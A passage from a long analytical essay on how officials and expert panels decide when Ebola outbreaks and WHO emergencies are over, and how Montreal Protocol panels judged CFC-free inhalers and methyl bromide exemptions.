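The 40 per cent figure is an estimate for Liberia. The researchers generally prefer improving surveillance to lengthening the wait, unless conflict or another obstacle makes improvement impossible. Their model leaves out infected travellers and survivors who still carry the virus, so it shows how poor surveillance weakens the 42-day rule but doesn't explain most of what went wrong in Liberia.

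Djaafara and colleagues were much more pessimistic. In most of their scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over was below 46 per cent after 42 days, and under-reporting reduced it further. The reporting rate made little difference if the count began when the last patient first had symptoms. In their main scenario, where each patient infected 0.6 others on average, reaching 95 per cent confidence took about 72 days from that point if known patients were perfectly isolated and 107 days if they were not isolated at all.

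The paper recommends a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's first symptoms and a final one after 90 more days of surveillance. Patients recover about 15 days after their first symptoms or die after about 8. The preliminary declaration would therefore come about one week later than it does now if the last patient recovers, and about two weeks later if the patient dies. Because this is still earlier than the 72 days required in the paper's best case, the surveillance afterwards is important.

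Their estimate of confidence is probably too low. The method counts every simulated outbreak that still has cases after a given day, apparently including those with earlier cases that health workers would have noticed during the wait. It therefore makes little use of the evidence from the wait. The model also allows for unreported cases only after the last reported one, a weakness that Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues (2025) identify in *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak*. This may partly explain why the reporting rate seemed to matter so little.

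*Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion about two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its model estimated that when officials declared the outbreaks over under the 42-day rule, the risk of further cases was 0.12 per cent in one and 0.01 per cent in the other. Officials willing to accept a 1 per cent risk could have declared them over 12 and 23 days sooner, respectively. But the model assumes that health workers detected every case.

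The model also assumes that a few patients cause most infections and about seven in ten infect nobody, which makes it easy to conclude that an outbreak has ended. Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, applied a similar model to the first of the two outbreaks, which had eight cases. Just before the second case, the model gave a 96 per cent probability that the outbreak was over. For an outbreak of Nipah virus in Bangladesh, the figure was 98 per cent. We should expect some surprises like these, because a single case that infects nobody is rarely studied. But the assumptions may also have been too optimistic.

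Ogi-Gittins and colleagues estimated when the response team could safely have left a 54-case outbreak in the Congo in 2018. They assumed that without the team each patient would again infect nearly three others. If health workers had found every case, the risk of further cases fell below 5 per cent by 23 July, one day before the team left. If they had found 80 per cent, the team should have stayed until 6 August, and if they had found half, until 27 August. Infections from a few missed cases may die out while a team is isolating patients and tracing contacts, but may start a new outbreak after it leaves.

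An outbreak can be "over" in several senses. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (Plank, Hart and colleagues, 2025) calculates three probabilities: that there will be no more infections, that there will be no more infections and no more reports of people already infected, and that existing infections will not start a lasting chain. An official who cares only about a large resurgence could reasonably declare the outbreak over earlier than one who has promised the public no more cases.

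### Uganda's two end dates

In 2026 Uganda and the WHO declared the end of the same outbreak a month apart, despite having a fixed rule for when to do so. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, including 15 in people infected in neighbouring Congo. The health minister declared the country free of Ebola on 28 July, counting 42 days from 16 June, when the last Ugandan patient left hospital. A Congolese patient did not go home until 16 July. According to allAfrica's *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the minister excluded this patient because the man had arrived hidden in a cargo truck and had no known contacts in Uganda.

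This reasoning is weak, because an imported patient can infect people as easily as a local one, and someone who travelled in hiding may have had contacts whom nobody traced. The WHO's regional director nevertheless defended the government, saying that people should judge it by the effectiveness of its response and not by procedural timelines (allAfrica, *WHO Defends Uganda's Early Declaration*, 2026). But the WHO kept to its own count and declared the outbreak over on 27 August, 42 days after the Congolese patient's discharge (Xinhua, *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda*, 2026). No further cases had appeared, so Uganda's early declaration did no visible harm.

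### Who ends an international emergency

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement among nearly all the world's states. They define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The WHO's director-general chooses an Emergency Committee from a roster of experts. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. It advises the director-general, who decides when an emergency begins and ends. Affected states can propose ending the emergency and argue their case before the committee.

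During an emergency the director-general issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. They do not bind states, and they lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. The committee therefore meets regularly to consider whether the emergency should continue. These meetings keep an emergency from being forgotten, but they do not force it to end. The polio emergency began in May 2014 and was still in force more than 11 years later.

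The West African Ebola emergency ended on 29 March 2016, although *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* records four new confirmed cases in Guinea since 17 March. The committee noted that all three of the worst-affected countries had completed both the 42 days and the 90 days of surveillance. They had done so only because the count ran from the last case in each country's original chain of transmission, as The Herald's *Ebola no longer a threat in West Africa* explains. Later clusters did not restart it. The smallpox commission had similarly decided that a laboratory escape did not count.

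The committee also judged that the risk of international spread was low and that the countries could contain new clusters. Two days later, a woman from the Guinean cluster died in Liberia. Two of her three sons also caught the virus but survived. Health workers traced more than 100 contacts and found no cases beyond the family, according to WHO's *Liberia and Guinea discharge final Ebola patients in latest flare-up*. The international emergency had ended before the last case, but the committee was right that the countries could contain new clusters.

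### COVID-19 and mpox

A rule requiring zero cases would not have worked for COVID-19, because the disease was going to stay. In January 2023 the committee thought the pandemic was probably at a turning point but advised keeping the emergency in place. On 4 May it advised ending the emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did so the next day. The committee had considered falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high immunity in the population, but acknowledged that new variants remained a danger. Tedros said the disease was still killing someone every three minutes and that he would reconvene the committee if necessary.

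The WHO had published no threshold for ending the emergency, so outsiders could not check its different decisions in January and May against a standard set in advance. Choosing a threshold would have been difficult because countries were testing much less by then, and reported case counts were no longer comparable with earlier ones. The decision also depended less on the virus itself than on whether an emergency was still the right way to manage it. The WHO moved to longer-term standing recommendations that August.

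The mpox (formerly monkeypox) emergency shows how much depends on the director-general. Tedros declared it in July 2022 even though nine members of the committee opposed doing so and six supported it. He ended it in May 2023 on the committee's advice, after reported cases had fallen by almost 90 per cent from one three-month period to the next.

In August 2024 the WHO Director-General declared a second mpox emergency because of a rapidly growing epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbouring countries. The first emergency had mainly concerned a different strain, which was spreading in countries where mpox had been rare, and ending it was not a mistake as far as that outbreak was concerned. But mpox had never stopped spreading in central Africa, even as cases fell globally.

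The second emergency ended in September 2025, when cases and deaths were falling in the Congo and several other countries, and scientists understood the disease better. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, kept its own continental emergency in force because cases were surging in other African countries. With no agreed test for ending an emergency, the two bodies could reasonably reach different decisions from much the same evidence.

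### The amended Regulations and the 2026 emergency

Amendments to the Regulations that took effect on 19 September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies to a communicable disease that meets, or is at high risk of meeting, three conditions: it spreads widely between and within countries, overwhelms health systems, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. The disease must also require rapid international action involving all parts of government. The director-general still decides when an emergency ends, without a numerical test.

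On 17 May 2026, Tedros used the new rules to declare the Bundibugyo epidemic in the Congo and Uganda an international emergency, but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congo's Ituri Province at that point. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two apparently unconnected patients had turned up in Uganda's capital, which suggested a much larger outbreak. He consulted the two governments but decided before the Emergency Committee met. Health Policy Watch reported that no director-general had done this before, and that the committee agreed with him when it met two days later.

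By 17 November the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. The committee met that day and advised continuing the emergency, and Tedros continued it the next day, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria had each begun a 42-day count after their cases. Under the fixed rule, an outbreak can therefore be declared over in one country while the emergency continues for all countries.

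### The costs of ending too early and too late

If officials declare an outbreak over too early, specialists leave and people take fewer precautions, so a missed case can spread further before anyone responds. Declaring it over too late keeps staff away from other diseases and prolongs the damage to trade and tourism. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava cite a study of South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, which concluded that officials had waited longer than necessary. However, the study assumed that they had detected every case.

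Delay can also make surveillance worse. The WHO opposes closing borders during outbreaks because travellers then use crossings that nobody monitors. In Uganda, some officials questioned whether to declare an outbreak at all because they feared for the economy. The United States still restricted travel from Uganda after the last patient there had recovered. A government that expects such restrictions to outlast the danger has less reason to report the next outbreak promptly.

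The 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Congo gives a rough idea of how to weigh a longer wait against the risk of a flare-up. If health workers had detected every case, keeping the response team there for two more weeks would have reduced the risk of further cases from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The wait was worthwhile only if a flare-up without the team would have done at least 25 times as much damage as two more weeks of the response would have cost, which is easy to believe for Ebola. The 42-day rule does not include this comparison, and the Emergency Committee can make it only informally.

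## How the ozone treaty's experts judged CFC-free inhalers ready

Under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, experts had to judge whether there was an alternative good enough for patients to give up inhalers that contained CFCs, whereas in the disease cases experts had to establish that something was absent. CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. In 1992 the treaty's parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing CFCs from 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

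CFCs were hard to ban in metered-dose inhalers, the small pressurised cans in which a propellant carries a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Many people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, depend on them, and the CFC versions were cheap and worked very well. The Parties therefore exempted these inhalers from the ban. Each year they had to decide, with expert advice, how much CFC the exemption still needed to cover.

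### Experts from the industries they assess

Under the Protocol, the Parties must convene panels of experts at least every four years to assess its controls. One of these is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which has 21 members and five technical committees, according to its *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026). The committees cover foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, the pesticide methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. The last of these, the Medical and Chemicals Technical Options Committee (MCTOC), deals with inhalers.

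Many committee members work for companies with a stake in its conclusions. The United Nations Environment Programme publishes their declarations of interest on its page *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. Takeshi Eriguchi, a co-chair, is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes several of the chemicals the treaty controls, as well as replacements for them. AGC pays for his participation. Steve Burns leads the development of respiratory medicines at AstraZeneca, which makes inhalers. Paul Atkins chairs a company that is developing a new inhalation device, and his wife owns shares in AstraZeneca. Some members have no such ties, including Emmanuel Addo-Yobo, a children's doctor in Ghana who treats asthma.

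The committee includes people from industry because they know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as whether a new propellant makes a valve stick or how quickly a factory could double its output. But their employers can gain or lose a lot from the committee's advice. A company with a CFC-free inhaler ready for sale would benefit if the committee found early that alternatives existed, and a company without one would benefit from delay. Having members from several companies offers some protection because their interests conflict, but it offers less protection against views that the whole industry shares.

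The Parties handle members' conflicts of interest through disclosure, under guidelines they adopted in Decision XXIV/8. Each year, members sign a new declaration covering their jobs, shareholdings, patents and similar rights, paid research and advice to governments, and the interests of their partners and dependants. They must also name whoever pays for their participation and report any material change within 30 days. These rules let governments see which members have a stake in a recommendation, but those members still help write it.

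### The essential-use test

The Parties set the criterion in 1992, in Decision IV/25, the twenty-fifth decision of their fourth meeting. TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009) reproduces it. A use of a controlled chemical is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, which includes its cultural and intellectual life.
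- There are no available alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and acceptable for the environment and health.

Asthma medicines easily meet the condition on health, so whether they counted as an essential use depended almost entirely on whether there were suitable alternatives. Even for an essential use, the Parties were to allow new production only if users had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks were insufficient.

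By 2009 the Panel had recommended exemptions for only a few uses: inhalers, some steps in making rocket motors for the Space Shuttle, laboratory work, and one firefighting chemical in Russia. It had declined to recommend them for servicing refrigerators or for certain other medical sprays.

### From the company's request to the Parties' decision

A company had to apply to its own government, usually in September or October, rather than directly to the Panel. If the government decided the request deserved support, it filed a nomination with the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, by 31 January.

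The technical committee then reviewed the nomination. It could put questions to experts the government had named, and members sometimes visited the factories. The Panel checked the committee's work and reported by 30 April that it either recommended the nomination or was unable to recommend it. A working group of all the Parties discussed the report in June or July, and the Parties made the decision at their annual meeting in the autumn, when they could attach conditions. The government then authorised the company to obtain the chemical, but the company still had to find a willing supplier.

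The treaty's rules allowed two-thirds of the Parties to approve an exemption by vote, but up to 2010 they had always decided by consensus, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) final rule in the Federal Register (2010).

Each exemption covered a set quantity of a particular chemical for a fixed period. The Panel reviewed the quantities every year, and every two years it reviewed whether each use was still essential. If a government did not file a new nomination, or the Parties rejected it or deadlocked, the exemption ended and the ban applied. Companies that wanted CFCs therefore had to keep making their case.

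A shortage between yearly meetings could have endangered patients. The Parties therefore let the Secretariat approve up to 20 tonnes in an emergency, after consulting the Panel, and report it to their next meeting. This was only roughly a tenth of what a single American inhaler, Combivent, was expected to use in a year.

### What counted as an alternative

The Parties approved the first inhaler exemptions in 1994, for use in 1996 and 1997. At that stage they treated CFC inhalers for asthma and COPD as a single use. FDA official Meyer (2007) called this a "macroscopic" determination in the presentation *FDA's NPRM on Removing the Essential-use Designations of 7 Marketed "Moieties"*. This approach worked well while there were hardly any alternatives.

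By late 1996 a CFC-free inhaler for one medicine was on sale in some countries, so only patients who took that medicine and lived in those countries had an alternative. In 1997 the Panel thought developed countries might make most of the switch by 2000 and would need very little CFC for inhalers by 2005. It warned that many things could alter this schedule, which did prove too optimistic. In 2002 the Parties noted with concern that some countries were moving slowly.

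They responded by defining the exemption more and more narrowly. Decision XII/2, from 2000, defined an inhaler product by its brand or company, its active ingredients and its strength. Any CFC inhaler that a developed country approved after the end of 2000 had to pass the two-part test individually. This essentially shut out new generic CFC inhalers, which companies could otherwise have launched under the general exemption while other companies were spending money to replace their own.

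Under the same decision, when a government found that a medicine or category of inhaler no longer needed CFCs at home, it notified the Secretariat, which published a list. Governments seeking exemptions then had to reduce their requests accordingly, so that their factories could not keep making CFC inhalers for countries that no longer allowed them.

In 2003, Decision XV/5 required each nomination to state the active ingredient, the intended market and the quantity of CFC. The Panel had to consider these details and any transition plan for that market in making its recommendation. The question changed from whether asthma patients needed CFC inhalers to whether, for example, patients in Germany still needed CFCs for a particular medicine. The narrower question is much easier to answer with evidence, because someone can check which products regulators have approved there and how much of each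 is on sale.

### Plans, end dates and quantities

A company that sells a profitable CFC inhaler has little reason to develop an alternative if the lack of one keeps its product legal. From 1996 the Parties therefore expected companies to show that they were working on alternatives, alone or with others, and to report their progress confidentially to their governments. By 2007 companies had to commit to reformulating each product, give a timetable, and show that they were seeking approval for the new version at home and abroad.

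Developed countries that wanted exemptions also had to submit a first transition strategy by January 1999. Under Decision XII/2, these strategies were to include criteria for deciding when CFC inhalers were no longer essential.

Decision XV/5 added a penalty concerning CFC inhalers for salbutamol (albuterol in the US), the most common quick-relief asthma medicine. Once the Parties' December 2005 meeting began, a developed country would receive no CFCs for any essential use unless it had submitted a plan with a specific date for ending its requests for CFCs for salbutamol inhalers. In 2005 the Parties also asked these countries to name a date by which they would propose rules to end most other uses of CFCs in inhalers.

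These rules steadily reduced the tonnage the Parties authorised. Governments removed medicines and markets from their nominations as alternatives arrived. From 2004, governments also had to account for the CFCs companies already held, aiming to leave no company with more than a year's supply. By the time the United States ruled on its last CFC inhalers for asthma and COPD, Combivent was expected to release 175 to 200 tonnes of CFCs a year, a significant portion of the total from American inhalers.

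Developing countries reached their own deadline in 2010. In 2008 the Parties let them apply for exemptions under most of the same rules, with later dates.

### The American regulator's tests

In the United States, a company needed the Parties' exemption to obtain new CFCs and a place on an FDA list to sell an inhaler containing them. The FDA created the list in 1978 but had no procedure for removing anything from it until 2002, when it set separate tests for medicines with and without a direct CFC-free replacement.

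The FDA applied four practical tests when a medicine such as salbutamol had a replacement with the same active ingredient. The replacement had to be about as convenient as the CFC version, meaning that it was as portable, took no more preparation and did not require much more strength or dexterity. Manufacturers had to be able to produce enough of it. The FDA also needed adequate data from American patients who had used it after approval. Finally, the available products had to serve the patients who had a medical need for the CFC version. An inhaler that had succeeded in trials could fail these tests because too few were on sale or because ordinary use had revealed problems. The FDA removed salbutamol from the list in a 2005 rule that took effect at the end of 2008.

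Seven other prescription inhalers had no CFC-free version on the market. The FDA would keep each of these on the list only if there were substantial technical barriers to making a CFC-free version, the CFC product provided an important health benefit that was otherwise unavailable, and its emissions were insignificant or justified by that benefit.

On 14 July 2005 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers on lung and allergy medicines about the seven. The table gives the advisers' views, as reported in Pink Sheet's *FDA Advisory Committee Splits On Combivent "Essential Use" Designation* (2005), and the dates the FDA eventually set.

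| Inhaler | Advisers' view in 2005 | Last date for CFC version | Main reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alupent | Not essential | 14 June 2010 | Already discontinued |
| Tilade | Not essential | 14 June 2010 | Already discontinued |
| Azmacort | Not essential | 31 December 2010 | Time for patients to switch |
| Intal | Essential, by a slim margin | 31 December 2010 | Time for patients to switch |
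| Aerobid | Not essential | 30 June 2011 | Time to launch a CFC-free version |
| Maxair | Not essential | 31 December 2013 | Time to get used to a different device |
| Combivent | Split 5–5, with two abstentions | 31 December 2013 | Time for older and sicker patients to switch |

### Why the advisers split on Combivent

Combivent contains two medicines, salbutamol and ipratropium, which open the airways in different ways. Its users had COPD, and many were elderly and took several other medicines. Each medicine was available separately in a CFC-free inhaler, and together the two inhalers delivered the same dose of ipratropium and almost the same dose of salbutamol. The advisers had to decide whether having both medicines in one inhaler was itself an important health benefit.

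Boehringer Ingelheim, which made the single inhaler Combivent, argued that patients using two inhalers instead would make more mistakes, skip more doses and have to take twice as many puffs. One study found that Combivent users took their medicine more reliably and had lower health costs than people who used two inhalers. But it was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The FDA accepted that some patients might do better with one inhaler but regarded this as a matter of convenience, which it could address by educating patients.

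The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how much an advantage in everyday use has to matter before it counts as an important health benefit. Neither the Protocol's criterion nor the FDA's more detailed version could settle that. More data on how reliably patients took their medicine would have helped, but someone would still have had to choose the threshold.

In its 2010 rule, the FDA found no substantial technical barriers to a CFC-free Combivent, which was enough to end the product's exemption whatever its health benefit. Much of the evidence came from the manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, through work that companies had to do to keep their exemptions. Boehringer had described clogged and sticking valves in its early attempts, but it also said it would apply for approval of a new version at the end of 2008 and expected to meet demand by 2011.

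The finding that a replacement was feasible did not mean that patients could already buy one. The company asked the FDA to wait until the agency had approved the new version. The FDA refused because it wanted a fixed date that patients and doctors could plan around, but it moved its proposed date from the end of 2009 to the end of 2013. This seems a sensible way to handle a close question. The later date gave the company time to finish its replacement and gave factories time to make more of the separate inhalers. If the replacement had failed, patients would have had to use two inhalers, which half of the voting advisers had apparently considered inadequate.

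A narrow majority of the advisers voted to keep Intal, mainly because a small and poorly defined group of patients might need it, but the FDA removed it as well.

### The result for patients

MCTOC's *2018 Assessment Report* concludes that manufacturers worldwide had stopped making CFCs for inhalers "without significant adverse impact to human health". This is a good result for a change that affected so many people with serious illnesses. However, the committee was assessing a transition that it and its predecessor had advised on, and some of its members worked for companies that sold the new inhalers. Its conclusion is also about health overall and doesn't rule out problems for some patients. The FDA received thousands of comments from patients about the replacements for Maxair, an inhaler that released its dose automatically when the patient breathed in, and some patients faced higher costs.

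The slow pace probably helped. By the time the last American CFC inhalers left the market, almost 18 years after the general ban, manufacturers had replaced most of the medicines and doctors had long experience with the new propellants. It also led to many more years of CFC emissions than the Panel had expected in 1997.

### The second change of propellant

Manufacturers replaced CFCs mainly with two hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), HFC-134a and HFC-227ea. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a causes about 1,300 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-227ea about 2,600 times as much. The CFCs they replaced cause 5,000 to 11,000 times as much, so the switch also reduced climate damage. The Panel's advice that the alternatives were environmentally acceptable was reasonable by the standards of the 1990s,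 but those standards have changed, and the Protocol now also controls HFCs under the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

By 2018 manufacturers were making about 800 million HFC inhalers a year, according to MCTOC. The roughly 11,500 tonnes of propellant in them had the same warming effect as about 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Inhalers accounted for about 2 per cent of the warming effect of all HFC emissions in 2016, but their share is growing as refrigeration and other industries switch to different chemicals.

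The two leading replacements are HFC-152a and HFO-1234ze(E), which cause much less warming. Neither has shown toxicity in safety studies so far. HFC-152a is more flammable than the propellant it would replace, so factories need new equipment to use it safely. It is also one of the HFCs that the Protocol controls.

TEAP's May 2026 report describes a transition to new inhaler propellants that has only just reached patients. The first inhaler to use one, AstraZeneca's Trixeo Aerosphere, is on sale in the United Kingdom and approved in the European Union. Chiesi, an Italian company, applied for British approval of another in December 2025. At least ten companies appear to be developing such inhalers, including three in India and one in Bangladesh. The FDA requires more laboratory work and clinical trials than its European counterpart. Meanwhile, in the year before the report, American regulators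 approved two new inhalers that use HFC-134a, and British regulators approved one. By contrast, Decision XII/2 required proof that any new CFC inhaler was essential.

The old propellants could also become scarce before the new inhalers are ready. One British company makes almost all the medical-grade HFCs for developed countries, by purifying industrial HFCs. The plants that make industrial HFC-134a typically cannot run below about 60 per cent of capacity, so some are closing or merging as other industries stop buying it. The European Union brought inhalers into its HFC quota system in 2025 and will review the effects on healthcare in 2028. The Panel thinks inhalers will probably need the old propellants into the early 2030s and that supplies will last that long, at a higher price. However, one major supplier expects limits on HFC-134a in regions such as Europe from 2030.

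Price matters most in poorer countries, where many patients already cannot afford the inhalers that prevent asthma attacks. Salbutamol accounts for about 33 billion of the 43 billion doses taken from pressurised inhalers each year, and in most low- and middle-income countries cheap HFC-134a versions dominate the salbutamol market. If inhalers with the new propellants cost much more, they may not be viable there until other manufacturers can make the propellants cheaply. An alternative that is ready for patients in Britain may therefore not be "economically feasible" in much of Africa. The same difficulty led the Parties to judge CFC inhalers market by market. They have agreed to return to the issue by 2027, after the Panel's next full assessment.

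## Expert findings on methyl bromide and whaling that governments did not follow

Governments mostly accepted their experts' advice on inhalers. They were less willing to accept it on methyl bromide, a pesticide that the same treaty controls, and let American farmers use more than the experts had recommended. Members of the International Whaling Commission may have erred in the other direction by keeping a ban on commercial whaling after their scientists had finished a method for setting safe catch limits.

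### A looser test for strawberries than for inhalers

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, worms, fungi and weeds. Growers put it into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and millers fumigate their buildings with it. It also carries bromine into the stratosphere, where the bromine destroys ozone. In 1997 the Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would cut production and imports to 30 per cent of the 1991 level by 2003 and to zero by 1 January 2005. Developing countries had until 2015.

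The test for methyl bromide was less strict than the essential-use test for inhalers, since a use did not have to matter to health or to society as a whole. A use was "critical" if going without the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption" and the user had no feasible alternative suited to the crop and local circumstances. As with CFCs, the Parties were to allow new production only if existing stocks fell short.

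The test did not define how large a disruption had to be, and it let the government making the request decide whether there would be one. Gareau (2010) argues in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that this wording moved attention from the welfare of society to the market position of particular growers. One study, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, predicted that a ban would hurt some strawberry growers and reduce their market share. Other economists put the final cost to growers at a fraction of the initial estimates. The two sides assumed different prices, yields and responses from buyers. They also measured different things, and a ban can cost a country little overall while ruining some of its farms.

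The growers had a reasonable case. Morrissey's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide* (2004) explains that they expected higher costs and had to compete with farmers in developing countries who could use the chemical for another ten years. Some alternatives to methyl bromide were not legal everywhere. TEAP's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006) found that technical alternatives existed for most uses, but users had less experience with them, sometimes applied them wrongly, and had few good economic studies to rely on.

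### The extraordinary meeting of March 2004

The United States first asked for exemptions for 2005 equal to 39 per cent of its 1991 level, and later for another 2 per cent. This was more for the first year of the ban than the treaty had allowed in each of the two years before. Several developing countries that used little methyl bromide objected. They had understood the exemptions as a small allowance for exceptional cases, and feared their farmers would lose sales to competitors who still had the chemical.

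The Parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003, where an American delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. Gareau treats this as a threat to leave the treaty. The passage he quotes does not go quite that far, but Morrissey reports that some members of Congress did threaten withdrawal.

The Parties then held the Protocol's first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal in March 2004. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) says that Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the expert committee on methyl bromide, explained that members had given a government the "benefit of the doubt" when they could not verify its information. Many delegates disliked this, but the Parties approved everything the committee had recommended, plus an addition for Spain, for a total of 13,256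 tonnes for 11 countries.

A "double cap" made the compromise possible. One cap limited how much methyl bromide a country's farmers and millers could use, and the other limited new production and imports to 30 per cent of the 1991 level. A country that needed more than the second cap allowed had to take the difference from its stocks. The American uses in the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005* add up to 8,942 tonnes, of which companies could produce or import 7,659. The United States had wanted exemptions lasting several years and the European Community had wanted them to shrink every year, but the Parties approved them for 2005 only.

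The second cap depended on good accounts of existing stocks, which the Parties did not have. American companies turned out to hold 9,974 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, more than the country's exemption for 2006. Some of it may have been meant for export or for uses outside the ban, such as quarantine treatment. Although the Parties' own criteria made stocks relevant, the committee did not reduce its recommendations to account for them and left that adjustment to the Parties.

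### What the United States requested and received

The table compares the American requests with the committee's recommendations and the amounts the Parties eventually granted, in tonnes.

| Year of use | Requested | Recommended | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 8,942 (by March 2004) | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 6,898 (in October 2004) | 8,082 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 4,339 (in September 2006) | 5,356 |

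The process continued after the first recommendations, so the grants for 2005 and 2006 do not prove that governments overruled their experts. For example, the grant for 2005 includes 611 tonnes that the Parties added in November 2004, after a supplementary American request.

For 2006, TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004) recommended 6,898 tonnes for the United States and declined to recommend another 2,183. When the Parties met in Prague in November 2004, several countries requesting exemptions called the committee's proposed 20 per cent cuts arbitrary and accused it of making policy, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–26 November 2004* (2004). The United States added that its request was only 1.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it had used in 1989, and that this last part was the hardest to give up. The committee replied that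 it had assessed each request individually.

The Parties could not settle the argument, so they granted the amounts they could agree on. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) shows that the United States was granted exactly the committee's figure. The Parties sent about 2,195 tonnes of other American requests back to the committee and deferred the decision on them to a second extraordinary meeting. The American government supplied more evidence in its *United States Request for Reconsideration for 2006* (2005).

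In July 2005 the Parties granted a further 1,177 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005). About 988 tonnes of this was for the disputed uses, so the United States received a little under half of the disputed amount. Most of it was for peppers, tomatoes and strawberries, and the Parties granted none of the request for replanting orchards.

The figures for 2008 are much clearer. The committee had already recommended 4,339 tonnes in its final report when the Parties granted 23 per cent more, which in effect reversed about half of the committee's proposed cut.

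The committee had disagreed about part of that cut. In 2006 it reached consensus on 86 of the 90 requests it reviewed. The other four were American requests for tomatoes, peppers, aubergines and strawberries in the south-east. The majority had assumed that growers could move a quarter of their production to alternatives in a year, citing experience in Spain, Italy and Australia. Four of the 31 members present objected that the committee should accept a government's timetable unless it had evidence against it. They pointed out that some countries had switched quickly because their regulators had restricted methyl bromide, and that Spain and Italy were still requesting exemptions.

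These criticisms of the 25 per cent figure are fair. But a rapid switch under tighter regulation is some evidence that one is possible, and a committee that always defers to the applicant's timetable provides little independent scrutiny. The four dissenters all came from one country and asked the Panel not to publish their names. The Panel's co-chairs agreed, with reservations, and asked the Parties whether to allow anonymous dissent in future.

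### New rules for the committee

The Parties rewrote the committee's procedures at the Prague meeting in 2004. The new rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, addressed complaints from both sides.

Critics of the exemptions gained a clear statement that the burden of proof lay with the government requesting one. If a government supplied too little information, the committee was to record that it was "unable to assess" the request, and could no longer give the government the benefit of the doubt. Members had to declare their interests, and about half were to come from developing countries.

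Governments seeking exemptions gained protection against unexplained cuts. The committee had to cite evidence for each cut and show where an alternative had worked in similar circumstances. It also had to submit its standard assumptions to the Parties for approval every year, and to set them aside for any government that showed its circumstances were different. A government that disliked a recommendation could send more information by early August and have the committee reassess the request before its final report in October.

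Under these rules, the committee was still willing to recommend much less than governments requested. In the first year it recommended 7,466 of the 8,151 tonnes requested for 2007, or 92 per cent, according to *7th Conference of the Parties to the Vienna Convention*, a report on the Parties' meeting that December. But in 2006 it recommended only 68 per cent of the tonnage before it. It also admitted much more readily that it lacked information. In May 2006 it placed 36 of the 90 requests in the "unable to assess" category, and it reassessed nearly all of them in August after governments had replied.

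### Did the governments fail, or the committee?

Gareau blames the wording of the test and the power of the United States. In his account, the committee reported in 2003 that alternatives were viable for all strawberry and tomato production, and the United States used studies of particular growing sites to override that finding. He also thinks the committee was compromised from the start because it included makers of methyl bromide. Unlike some CFC makers, who could gain from a ban, these companies had no alternatives to sell.

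Kohler's chapter *Balancing Expertise* (2019) gives the committee more of the responsibility. According to the chapter, the Nairobi talks failed because the committee had declined to rule on whether governments' claims that they lacked alternatives were valid. At the Montreal meeting, one of the committee's members set up a table of melons, herbs, pistachios and dates that farmers had grown without methyl bromide, in protest against the committee's recommendation to approve most of the exemptions.

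Kohler's account fits the Montreal meeting better, since the Parties approved what the committee had recommended. Gareau's explanation works better for 2008, when the committee did recommend a large cut and the Parties restored half of it. The two problems are probably connected. The committee had deferred to governments in its first round, so it looked inconsistent when it began to refuse them in the second, which made it easier to call the cuts arbitrary.

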